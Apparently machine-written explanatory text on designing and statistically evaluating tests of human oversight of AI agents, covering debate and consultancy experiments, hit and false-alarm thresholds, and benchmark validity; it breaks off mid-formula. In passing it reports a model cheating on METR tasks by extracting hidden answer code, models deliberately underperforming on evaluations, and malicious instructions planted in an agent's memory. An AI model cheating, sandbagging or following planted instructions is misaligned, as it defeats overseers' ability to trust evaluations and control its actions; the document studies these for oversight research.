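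Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants in each task because that person did far better alone than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They disclosed this reason, which was sensible because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. They also acknowledged that the exclusions make it harder to observe cases where the chatbot fails to help. A rule written in advance, such as "we will include only people who score below the model when working alone", would have removed any suspicion that the results influenced who was excluded.

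In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) doubted that the success on MMLU came from skilled oversight. They reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to be right after longer conversations with the chatbot. This suggests a simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the chatbot's answers to the rest. The person and chatbot together can then outperform either alone, even if the person never detects an error in the chatbot's reasoning. This strategy stops working once the chatbot can correctly answer every question the person can.

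To test this, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that their 192 participants would probably not know how to answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to a language model that had previously answered exactly three of the four correctly. The researchers preregistered eight hypotheses and the statistical result that would support each.

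Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which supported the prediction that the model would help them. Another prediction was that people with the model would do better than the model alone, but their 71% was significantly below the model's 75%. Participants would have done better on average by accepting every answer the model gave.

Uplift was about 1.3 in both this experiment and the MMLU experiment, but synergy was 1.15 in the MMLU experiment and only 0.95 here. Someone who compared people only with their own unassisted performance would have concluded that the two experiments had similar results.

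Without review, every answer is accepted, so these participants were less accurate than the no-review comparator, which is easy to beat on H. Accuracy counts both kinds of error, and they lost more by overruling the model's right answers than they gained by catching its wrong ones. An earlier review by Vaccaro and others, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found a similar pattern in 106 experiments. The combination of people and AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it did better than either alone when the people were better.

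### Why experiments on debate disagreed

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side has an advantage even when the judge knows less than either debater. In the early experiments, people wrote the arguments.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave online workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a long story. In one condition they had only the story. A second condition added short quotations chosen to support each answer, and a third added both the quotations and an argument for each side. The quotations improved accuracy, but the arguments did not improve it further. Without the quotations-only condition, the improvement would have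 appeared to come from the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might have failed because neither side responded to the other. If so, judges should do better when each side also answers the other's argument. The team tested this prediction in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), giving judges up to five minutes. The judges chose correctly 72% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 75% of the time with only the story and quotations. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of the predicted benefit.

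A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, reached the opposite conclusion using stories from the same collection. Their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a "consultancy", in which a single expert argued for one answer. The two lines of work differ in several ways that could explain this:

- Michael and colleagues' judges never saw the story, only the passages that the debaters quoted, so they depended on the debaters much more.
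- They could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked, at a small cost to their score.
- Most of the debaters belonged to a university debating team.
- The comparator was a consultant whom the researchers had assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Both results can be correct, because a debate may be better than listening to an expert who lies half the time and still be no better than looking at the evidence yourself. The first experiments could refute the claim that arguments add something to quotations, but not the claim that an opponent makes a dishonest expert less dangerous, because they had no condition with a single dishonest expert. The later experiment could refute the second claim but not the first, because its judges never saw quotations without arguments.

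A consultant who is wrong half the time is also a poor stand-in for most AI systems people use. Dishonest consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, so they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest consultants, assuming equal numbers of each. If the consultant were honest nine times out of ten and judges behaved the same way, they would be right about 85% of the time, which is as good as debate. Judges who always believed this consultant would be right 90% of the time. Michael and colleagues chose a consultant who is wrong half the time to represent a worst case, in which training has taught a model to sound right whether or not it is. The result is relevant to that threat model, but it doesn't show that debate would improve on an adviser who is usually honest.

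The experiment also used GPT-4 as an AI debater. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). The researchers expect debate to become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing. This is plausible, but their evidence for the trend is a comparison between GPT-4 and human debaters. They also added the consultancy and AI conditions partway through data collection, and the participants changed over those months.

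These experiments are now mostly of interest for their designs, since GPT-4 is far behind current models. More recently, Recchia and colleagues changed the comparison by letting the model give its own preferred answer instead of assigning it a side, an arrangement called open consultancy. Half of their participants first read an argument for each answer. These participants did not do significantly better overall, but they did better on questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not predicted that result in this form, so it is unconfirmed but a good hypothesis for another experiment.

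*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with judging the answer alone, and finds that debate helps a weaker judge give a stronger model better rewards. The result concerns training, so it doesn't settle whether a person should approve an agent's command. The paper also cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. A claim about oversight therefore needs to specify how much more capable the system is than its overseer.

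*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. It distinguishes between errors in the check itself, which may pass a false claim, and errors by the person, who may carry out the check incorrectly. This distinction is useful for the measure slot. If developers follow their checklist perfectly and still approve a bad command, the company needs a better checklist, because more training in the present one won't help.

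### Rival hypotheses

A prediction is easier to learn from if people also write down what they would expect to see if it were wrong. The company in the example predicted that explanations would help developers. Explanations could also mislead developers, or make them suspicious by giving them more to doubt.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two such rivals, using language models rather than people as overseers. Each model decided whether to accept a restaurant recommendation that had to satisfy several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations violated exactly one criterion, and in those cases the customer reviews on display always included one that revealed the violation.

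The researchers varied the "procedural trace", an account of the checks that the recommending assistant claimed to have made. It had four versions: no trace, a short summary, a detailed account covering every criterion, and a detailed account with an added claim that the assistant had double-checked one criterion. When the recommendation was bad, this was the criterion it violated, so the claim was false. The researchers also varied whether each customer review was labeled with the restaurant's name. Five models judged 19 tasks three times in every combination, which produced 4,551 usable judgments.

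Under the "gullibility" hypothesis, an impressive trace would make overseers miss errors, so H and sensitivity (d′) would fall. Under the "over-scepticism" hypothesis, a longer trace would give overseers more to doubt, so they would reject more good recommendations. F would rise and the criterion (c) would fall, but sensitivity need not change. Either effect could reduce accuracy, so accuracy alone could not distinguish between the hypotheses.

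The results favoured over-scepticism. Without restaurant labels, going from no trace to the most elaborate one had these effects across the five models:

| Measure | No trace | Most elaborate trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| H | 99% | 100% |
| F | 39% | 60% |
| d′ | 2.42 | 2.68 |
| c | −0.94 | −1.58 |

The models still caught almost every error, but they rejected far more sound work.

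Chen and colleagues also predicted that part of the effect came from overseers not knowing which restaurant a review described. When they labeled each review with its restaurant, the odds of rejecting a good recommendation fell by about two thirds. Missing labels were only part of the cause, because longer traces still increased false alarms in three of the five models. Even with labels, Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 25% of good recommendations to 65% as traces got longer. The two models that changed little were both made by Anthropic. Because the models differed so much, the average across all five is not a good guide to how any one of them behaves.

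The test of gullibility was rather mild because the evidence of each violation was always in view, and the models found nearly all the violations even without a trace. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a trace might still hide a harder-to-find error. With H so close to 100%, the values of d′ also depend heavily on the statistical correction for extreme rates, so the small increase in d′ means little.

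Nor does the study show how people would respond. People might be reassured by an explanation and approve more of everything, which is gullibility in the ordinary sense but would not necessarily lower d′. For the company's developers, there are therefore at least four hypotheses:

- If explanations inform developers, H should rise while F stays the same or falls.
- If explanations mislead them about bad commands in particular, H should fall while F stays about the same.
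- If explanations reassure them about everything, H and F should both fall.
- If explanations make them suspicious, H and F should both rise.

Suppose H rises by 10 points and F by 8. The company's prediction has failed because F rose by more than 5 points, though the team would have declared success if it had measured only H. The explanations have probably made developers more suspicious without telling them much, and the company could try shorter ones.

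### Declaring the assumptions

A failed prediction does not by itself show which belief was wrong (the Duhem-Quine problem), so a team should list the other assumptions behind the prediction before the test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require AI developers to list and justify their assumptions whenever they use evaluations to argue that a model is safe. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if these were inadequate.

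Any conclusion from tests that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities depends on three assumptions. The first is that the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. The second is that the test tasks are good enough proxies that a model which fails them could not succeed at the dangerous task. The third is that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities, which they may not do if they lack the right techniques or the model deliberately underperforms.

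In a test of oversight, the proxy assumption is that overseers who catch the planted failures can also catch the real ones. The third assumption is now that the red team seriously tried to get past the overseers.

Predictions about future models need further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear early enough to act on. Barnett and Thiergart think several of these cannot currently be justified. A company that applies this year's result to next year's agent has a similar problem, because it must assume that the new agent's mistakes will be no harder to spot.

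For the trial of explanations, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Effect on the result if it is false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The planted commands are destructive and the others are sound | Some correct decisions count as errors | Independent engineers classify the commands |
| The explanations appear on the screen as planned | A real benefit may not show up | Record the screens |
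| The agent behaves the same way in both conditions | Explanations get credit or blame for something else | Record the agent's output in every session |
| The planted mistakes are no easier to spot than real ones | Developers look too good | Compare them with past incidents |
| Developers work as they normally do | Developers probably look too good | Compare review times with an ordinary week |
| The threat model covers the failures that matter | A serious danger goes untested | Ask outside experts what is missing |

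Recchia and colleagues' experiment shows the value of recording what the AI does. They examined 72 conversations after which participants answered correctly even though the model had earlier given the wrong answer. Not all of these were clearly successes of human oversight, because in 20 of them the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, and the participant may only have had to agree with it. In 40 others, participants had drawn contradictions out of the model, worked out the answer from several pieces of information, or both.

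The team should check the whole list before anyone sees the results, because after a good result few people will ask whether the planted mistakes were too easy. It should also decide what will happen if a check fails. For instance, if the explanations did not appear on half of the screens, the team could discard those sessions regardless of what the developers decided in them.

Some apparent excuses for a failed prediction describe conditions that the prediction already covered. Suppose H does not rise, and the records show that most developers never read the explanations. The prediction has still failed, because it was about developers on a normal working day with up to 100 requests, and explanations they don't read under those conditions don't protect the company's data. The team does, however, learn little from the trial about how useful the explanations would be to someone who read them.

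## Setting success criteria before the data

The threshold in a refuting result such as "H below 90%" should come from the amount of harm that people are prepared to tolerate. If the team chose 90% because it sounds high, nobody can tell whether developers who pass make the agent safe enough to use.

### From tolerated harm to a threshold

Suppose overseers review N actions in some period, and a share π of them (the prevalence) is bad. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F then give the expected number of errors of each kind:

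> harmful approvals = N · π · (1 − H)
>
> wrongful rejections = N · (1 − π) · F

If the company can tolerate at most T harmful approvals and W wrongful rejections, it can solve for the thresholds:

> H ≥ 1 − T / (N · π)
>
> F ≤ W / [N · (1 − π)]

If 40 developers each review 100 commands a day, they review 80,000 over four weeks (20 working days). If 0.1% of these, or 80, are destructive, a company that can tolerate eight harmful approvals needs an H of at least 90%. If each wrongful rejection wastes three minutes and the company will accept losing 15 minutes of each developer's day, it can allow 4,000 wrongful rejections in total, so F can be at most 5%.

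Meeting both thresholds requires a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.93. Developers with a d′ of 2.12 cannot meet both, however readily they refuse commands. If they refuse enough commands to reach an H of 90%, their F rises to about 20%. The company could find this out with a small pilot before paying for a full trial.

The threshold for H also depends heavily on the prevalence, which the company has to estimate. If experts find five destructive commands in a random sample of 5,000, the best estimate is 0.1%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.03% to 0.23%. At the high end, H must be about 96% to keep harmful approvals down to eight. Using the high end is safer because an estimate that is too low makes the threshold too lenient.

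When bad actions are rare, even a modest F produces many false alarms. With a prevalence of 0.1%, an H of 80% and an F of 10%, overseers who review 100,000 commands refuse 80 of the 100 bad ones and 9,990 of the sound ones. That is about 125 false alarms for each hit, so review beats no review only if approving a bad command is at least 125 times as harmful as refusing a sound one. A security team handling appeals against these refusals would also find more than 99% of them justified, and might soon stop reading them. At the same H, getting one false alarm per hit would require an F of about 0.08%, and therefore a d′ of about 4.

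Counting approvals treats them all as equally harmful, though a backup may reverse the damage from one and not another. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates the probability of a failure from the probability that the failure does harm, and notes that containment reduces only the second. It also holds that an irreversible harm is never acceptable just because its expected value is small, so irreversible harms need their own limit. Suppose one destructive command in 100 is irreversible, and the company can tolerate approving one such command in ten years. The developers would face about 104 irreversible commands in those ten years, so H must be at least 99% for these commands.

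### Who should choose the limits

No statistical method can settle whether eight harmful approvals in four weeks are tolerable. The company bears the loss from wrongful rejections, but its customers may bear much of the loss when data disappears, so a company that sets both limits alone has an incentive to be lenient about H. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that people who neither operated an agent nor delegated authority to it can suffer the consequences of its actions. They want these people to have separate channels for notice, contestation and remedy. By the same reasoning, customers, or a regulator acting for them, should have a say in T. The company can reasonably set W itself.

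One objection is that outsiders may demand an impossible limit, because false alarms don't affect them. A limit of zero harmful approvals would force overseers to refuse nearly everything. The company can respond by publishing the trade-off. For developers with a d′ of 2.12, reducing harmful approvals from 16 to 8 raises wrongful rejections from about 8,000 to about 16,000. Outsiders can then choose an achievable limit or decide that the agent should have no access to production data.

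The developers who act as overseers also have an interest in how the threshold is set. Douer and Meyer warn that people can carry full legal responsibility for outcomes they have little power to change, and become "moral crumple zones" when the system fails. A threshold that no developer could meet in the time available would give the company someone to blame without making the data any safer. Developers should therefore be able to challenge a threshold before the company adopts it.

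### What a clean result can show

Suppose overseers refuse every one of n planted failures. If their true miss rate were m, the probability of this would be (1 − m)ⁿ, assuming independent trials. We can rule out any m for which that probability is below 5%, which leaves an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of

> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 59 trials and no misses, the bound is just under 5%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 trials with no misses. The "rule of three" approximates the bound as 3/n, where n is the number of trials. The company that needs an H of 99% on irreversible commands would have to plant about 300 of them and see no misses.

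A clean result cannot be interpreted without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding convention may not even mean that no events occurred.

*VERIFICAGENT* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfect score can fall far short of proof. In the system it describes, an agent that operates office software stores lessons from past tasks in a memory, which human experts check before the agent uses it. The researchers gave the agent 60 malicious instructions in ten classes, one at a time, to see whether any would end up in the memory. Automated filters stopped 47, and human reviewers found and removed the other 13, for a reported final infiltration rate of 0%.

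Thirteen hits in 13 trials put the upper bound on the reviewers' miss rate at about 21%. No successes in 60 attempts against the filters and reviewers together put the upper bound on the success rate at about 5%. Both bounds assume independent trials, which is doubtful because instructions in the same class are probably alike.

The reviewers checked stored text, so their score is weak evidence about people who approve live actions. The main text doesn't state how many reviewers took part or how many sound entries they removed, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. An attack counted as successful only if the instruction stayed in memory with a Levenshtein distance of at most 2, normally no more than two changed characters. A reworded instruction with the same meaning would not have counted, so the researchers may have missed some successful attacks.

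Requiring a perfect score can also fail good overseers. If the claim is a miss rate below 5%, developers who miss only 1% would still miss at least once in 59 trials about 45% of the time. A test with 181 trials that allows up to four misses gives the same 95% confidence, and these developers would pass it about 96% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI systems, recommends starting with the required failure rate, assuming the true rate is about half that, and choosing enough test cases to limit the chances of passing a bad system and of failing a good one. For a required miss rate of 10% and a true rate of 5%, limiting these chances to 5% and 20%, respectively, takes roughly 185 trials.

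A clean result, meaning one with no failures, is weaker evidence when the failure rates being compared are low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, one with twice the failure rate of the other. In 520 trials, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is good evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. More trials help, and so do trials on which good and bad systems perform very differently. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a method that elicits harm from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones provides more evidence from one attempt that elicits no harm than a method with rates of 90% and 85% provides from five. Similarly, in a test of oversight, a disguised command that gets past nearly every developer does little to separate attentive developers from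 careless ones.

### Trials that are not independent

Thirty overseers who each judge ten planted failures produce 300 decisions, but these contain less information than 300 decisions by different people. A careless overseer may miss several. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from stable differences between people. With m trials per person,

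> effective trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

If ρ is 0.1, the 300 decisions are equivalent to about 158 independent decisions (300 / 1.9). With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 1.9% instead of 1%.

Adding trials per person can't make up for having too few overseers. With 30 overseers and the same ρ, the effective number of decisions can never exceed 300, however many commands each one judges. Doubling the overseers to 60, with ten trials each, gives 316. The team should estimate ρ from a pilot and use it to decide how many overseers to recruit. If everyone judges the same ten commands, the decisions also cluster by command, and the analysis has to account for that.

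AI developers face a similar problem when they report test results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* found that OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither kind of count can be used as a number of independent trials.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes rules for evaluating AI systems, gives a good example of setting criteria in advance. In one of its tests, a check wrongly admitted none of 20 components, which put the upper bound on its wrong-admission rate at 13.9%. This was below the 20% tolerance the researchers had fixed beforehand, so they declared the check safe under those conditions. They also reported a bound of 5.4% from splitting the same data into 54 smaller units, but only as a descriptive figure, and based their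 decision on the 20 components.

### When is a difference large enough to matter?

Many claims compare two arrangements. In VerificAgent, a tool that highlights suspicious phrases cut the time for checking a memory entry from about 72 seconds to 8.4. This is a great improvement if reviewers still catch as many bad entries, but Nguyen and colleagues report only the times for this comparison.

To find out, a team first needs a smallest effect of interest, the smallest difference that would change its decision. It can use the harm formula again to set this. If developers face 80 destructive commands in four weeks, a 5-point fall in H means four more harmful approvals. If the company would accept at most four more in return for faster reviews, the margin is 5 points.

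An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool for showing that a change is harmless. It asks whether the data are compatible with no difference at all, and a small enough trial is compatible with almost anything. A non-inferiority test instead asks whether the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. Suppose developers have an H of 90% without a new tool and 88% with it:

| Effective trials per group | 90% confidence interval for the change in H | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
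|---|---|---|
| 150 | −7.9 to +3.9 points | Undecided |
| 1,000 | −4.3 to +0.3 points | Not inferior |
| 2,000 | −3.6 to −0.4 points | Not inferior, though slightly worse |

In the smallest trial, the difference is not statistically significant, so a careless team might announce that the tool is just as good. In the largest trial, the tool is significantly worse than no tool, but the loss is small enough for the company to accept.

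An equivalence test adds an upper limit, so the whole interval must lie between −5 and +5 points. This suits a claim that something makes no practical difference in either direction, such as that developers treat two versions of the agent alike. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* applies a similar rule to test whether an extra factor improves predictions. The improvement was at most 0.0066 on the chosen scale, below the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set for a negligible change, so they left the factor out.

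If the margin allows each new tool to be 5 points worse than the last, four replacements could lower H by 20 points without failing a test. The team should therefore compare each new tool with the original arrangement or add a test of H against a fixed minimum.

### A rule with three verdicts

Three verdicts are better than only "pass" and "fail", which force the team to treat weak evidence as strong. The claim is supported if the confidence interval lies entirely on the side of the threshold the claim predicts, refuted if it lies entirely on the other side, and undecided if it includes the threshold.

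Suppose testers plant 200 destructive commands among the requests of 40 developers, five for each. With a ρ of 0.1, these are worth about 143 independent trials. For a threshold of 90% and a 5% risk of error in each direction, the rule is roughly:

- supported if the developers refuse at least 189 of the 200;
- refuted if they refuse 171 or fewer;
- undecided if they refuse between 172 and 188.

A company that wants to be surer before it gives up on its developers can move the lower boundary down, for instance to 160, but it must do so before the trial. The wide middle range is a reason to run a larger test, since even developers with a true hit rate of 95% would get the verdict "supported" only about two thirds of the time.

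The false-alarm rate needs its own rule. The same developers would judge almost 80,000 sound commands in four weeks, but if ρ is again 0.1, these are worth only about 400 independent trials because they come from only 40 people. With a limit of 5%, an observed F below about 3.2% would support the claim, and one above about 6.8% would refute it.

The full claim should count as supported only if both H and F pass, and as refuted if either clearly fails. Because chance alone could make either one fail, the risk of wrongly refuting the claim can approach 10% when the developers are exactly at both limits. A team that finds this risk too high can use wider intervals for refutation.

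The rule should also specify what happens after an undecided result. A sensible default is to keep the existing restrictions on the agent and collect more data. The team cannot keep adding developers until the verdict is "supported", because each extra look at the data is another chance to pass by luck. If the team wants to look more than once, it has to plan the looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each than a single look would require.

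### Measures beyond detection

Limits on H and F don't cover overseers who act too late, choose the wrong remedy or cannot keep up with the work.

Whether reviewers can sustain the measured H depends on the time each review takes and the number of reviews. Nguyen and colleagues expect that a deployed assistant may produce thousands of memory events a day. One reviewer would need seven hours of continuous reading to check 3,000 entries at 8.4 seconds each, and 60 hours at 72 seconds each. A team should therefore state the largest number of reviews per person for which its claim holds, and run the test at that number. It could also set a limit on how far H may fall between the first and last hour of a shift.

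Testers can measure the quality of an intervention by scoring what happens afterwards, since a badly timed stop can itself do damage. R-BED suggests running otherwise identical tests with the control on and off, and comparing how often a failure leads to harm. To be cautious, it recommends using the upper bound on that rate with the control and the lower bound without it. Suppose 60 of 100 planted failures damage a test database when nobody reviews them, and 10 of 100 do so when developers can step in. The simple estimate is that oversight prevents five sixths of the damage. The cautious comparison uses about 16% with oversight and 51% without, which supports a claim of only about two thirds.

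Recovery should have its own criterion, because some bad actions will get through at any realistic H. The team could let a planted deletion succeed on a copy of the system, then require that developers notice within an hour and restore all the data within four hours. Few published evaluations show how to do this. In their review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai found that researchers had documented agents' growing capabilities more convincingly than recovery or independent verification, and often evaluated these safeguards only in settings that can be reset. They propose giving an agent more scope only when evidence shows that people can detect its failures, recover safely and keep suitable control.

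If the team uses several measures, it has to decide which ones determine the verdict. If it tests five unrelated measures at the 5% level and reports whichever looks best, it has about a 23% chance of finding a success where there is none. Requiring all five to pass avoids this but makes the test harder to pass. Otherwise, the team should choose one or two measures for the verdict and treat the rest as background.

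### The scoring rule

Thresholds are of little use if people can disagree about what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in the time it takes human experts, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon depended enormously on how METR scored these attempts:

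| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. People could still cite 11 hours to show that the model was relatively limited, or 270 to impress investors, but the rule settles which figure is METR's usual measure. It doesn't make that measure reliable, because the result still depends on how many cheating attempts METR detected. METR considered none of the three values robust, and relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

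Even careful testers find faults in their scoring after they start using it. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors. Open-ended tasks are also difficult to score because someone has to judge the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one new task required models to design evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. For tasks like this, the scoring rule has to specify who the judges are and how they settle disagreements.

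Oversight tests also have ambiguous cases. Suppose developers face 100 planted commands. They refuse 70, approve 15 but stop them before any damage, and question the agent about another 10, which it then withdraws. They approve the last five and let them run. H is 70% if only refusals count, 85% if timely stops count too, and 95% if withdrawn commands also count. Discarding the 25 ambiguous cases gives 93%. With a threshold of 90%, whether the developers pass depends only on the scoring rule.

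For a claim that developers prevent damage, a timely stop should probably count as a success. A withdrawn command is harder to classify, because the agent may have corrected itself without the developer noticing a problem. A rehearsal with a few developers, whose results the team discards, will reveal most such cases before anyone knows which rule would favour the product. If a case first appears in the real trial, the team can calculate the result under each reasonable rule and call the claim undecided if the conclusions differ.

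## Building the benchmark and keeping it on the question

A team can fix its thresholds and scoring rule in advance and still test the wrong thing. Suppose every destructive command in the test contains the word "production", and hardly any sound command does. Developers who refuse anything containing that word will reach an H of 90% with an F below 5%, even if they cannot tell a destructive command from a sound one. Such a benchmark lacks construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure.

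### From the phenomenon to the claim

Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a chain from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. In GSM8K, a benchmark for language models, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve school maths problems, the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly, and the claim is about how well the model reasons. For the coding agent, the phenomenon is developers' ability to stop destructive commands that the agent proposes by mistake. The task is to approve or refuse commands, the metric is H together with F, and the claim is about what developers will do on ordinary working days.

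The task may cover only part of the phenomenon. If testers plant only deletions, they leave out commands that overwrite records or make them public. To find such gaps, the team can sort past incidents into classes and count the planted commands in each. If a class has none, the team should plant some or exclude that class from its claim.

The task may also require skills unrelated to the phenomenon. Developers might miss a planted command because they rarely use the scripting language it is written in. In a pilot, testers can ask the developers to explain what a few harmless commands do. If the developers can't, the testers should switch to a language the developers use at work.

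Gekker and colleagues describe a harder case, a task meant to measure whether an AI model can discover new security flaws. If the flaw was in the model's training data, the task measures memory. If the model can search the web, it may find a published description of the flaw. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but real attackers have that access. An oversight test has the same problem if it reuses old incidents, because developers can look them up in the company's incident log. Using new mistakes in the test is better than taking the log away, since developers would have the log at work.

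The metric counts a hit when a developer refuses a destructive command because it is badly formatted, even though the developer would have approved a tidier one. Testers can ask for a one-line reason after some of the refusals in the pilot. If many of the reasons don't mention the danger, testers need to rewrite the planted commands so that the danger is the only thing wrong with them.

Finally, the claim may go beyond what the score supports. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that a score of 60% on a standard set of questions supports a prediction about similar questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set. Scores also depend on the test setup. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one kind of security flaw, but with better supporting software it exploited 71% at the first attempt. Similarly,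 an H measured on one approval screen reflects both the developers and that screen. If the company plans to change the screen, it should test both versions in the pilot and, if the results differ, limit its claim to one of them.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues reviewed how well language-model benchmarks maintain this chain. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

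Nearly all of the 445 articles had at least one weakness. While 78.2% defined the phenomenon they measured, 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the articles, and 53.4% presented evidence that their benchmark was valid.

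Some of these judgements are uncertain, because experts who coded the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and it did not examine tests of human overseers.

The scarcity of real-world tasks is the most worrying finding for oversight. An invented task can fairly test a model's arithmetic. But overseers often fail because they are bored, hurried or used to seeing nothing wrong, and a short session of invented commands removes all those conditions.

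Arguments for validity are usually verbal, but Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to test validity statistically, using many language models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. A standard method from psychology explains such patterns in terms of a few underlying abilities. In this case, one "ability" accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, but it largely tracked the models' size.

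Kearns therefore built a model that treats size as one influence on ability, and ability as an influence on scores that also contain measurement error. He tested it by predicting scores on tasks he had left out. Its average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the main rival method, and it did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The method is promising, but it can't yet be used to establish that a benchmark is valid.

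The finding about size is a warning for oversight tests, where a general readiness to refuse could have the same effect. Suppose two developers both have a d′ of 2 for deletions and for leaked passwords, but one has a criterion of 0 and the other a criterion of 1. The first will catch 84% of both kinds of failure and the second only 50%. A team that looks only at H might conclude that the first developer has more "oversight skill", although only their criteria differ. If H for different kinds of failure is strongly correlated across developers in the pilot, the team should check whether d′ is correlated too, because if it isn't, the benchmark has mostly measured how readily developers refuse.

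### Making planted failures resemble real ones

Incident logs contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so a benchmark whose planted failures are drawn from them will probably be too easy. Bean and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics. Exams designed to be taken without a calculator use convenient numbers, so a model's score on one doesn't predict how it will handle awkward numbers. The team should also have experts examine a random sample of approved commands and add any bad ones to the benchmark.

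If there still aren't enough, testers can change the situation without changing the command. For instance, they can take a deletion that the agent proposed in a test database and show it in a session connected to production. The command is still exactly what the agent would write, and only the database name reveals the danger. The test screen should show that name only if the real screen does.

Writing new commands from scratch is riskier, because their style can reveal that they were planted. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The model that had produced a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in these judgements, mainly because of that model's style. If one model writes the planted commands and another writes the rest, developers may learn to recognise the first model's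 style.

To check for this, testers can show pairs of bad commands, one planted and one real, to developers who won't take part in the trial, and ask which is planted. Someone guessing would get 60 or more of 100 pairs right only about 3% of the time. If the developers do that well, the testers should ask what gave the planted commands away and fix it.

The benchmark also needs sound commands that look dangerous. Suppose it contains 20 destructive deletions and 180 sound commands, of which only nine are deletions. A developer who refuses every deletion gets an H of 100% and an F of 5%. If the testers include 20 harmless deletions among the 180 sound commands instead of nine, the same developer's F rises to 11%. F for harmless deletions alone is 100%, which shows that the developer cannot tell them from destructive ones.

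Adding suspicious-looking commands makes the test harder than the job, so the team must correct for their number:

> F at work = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂

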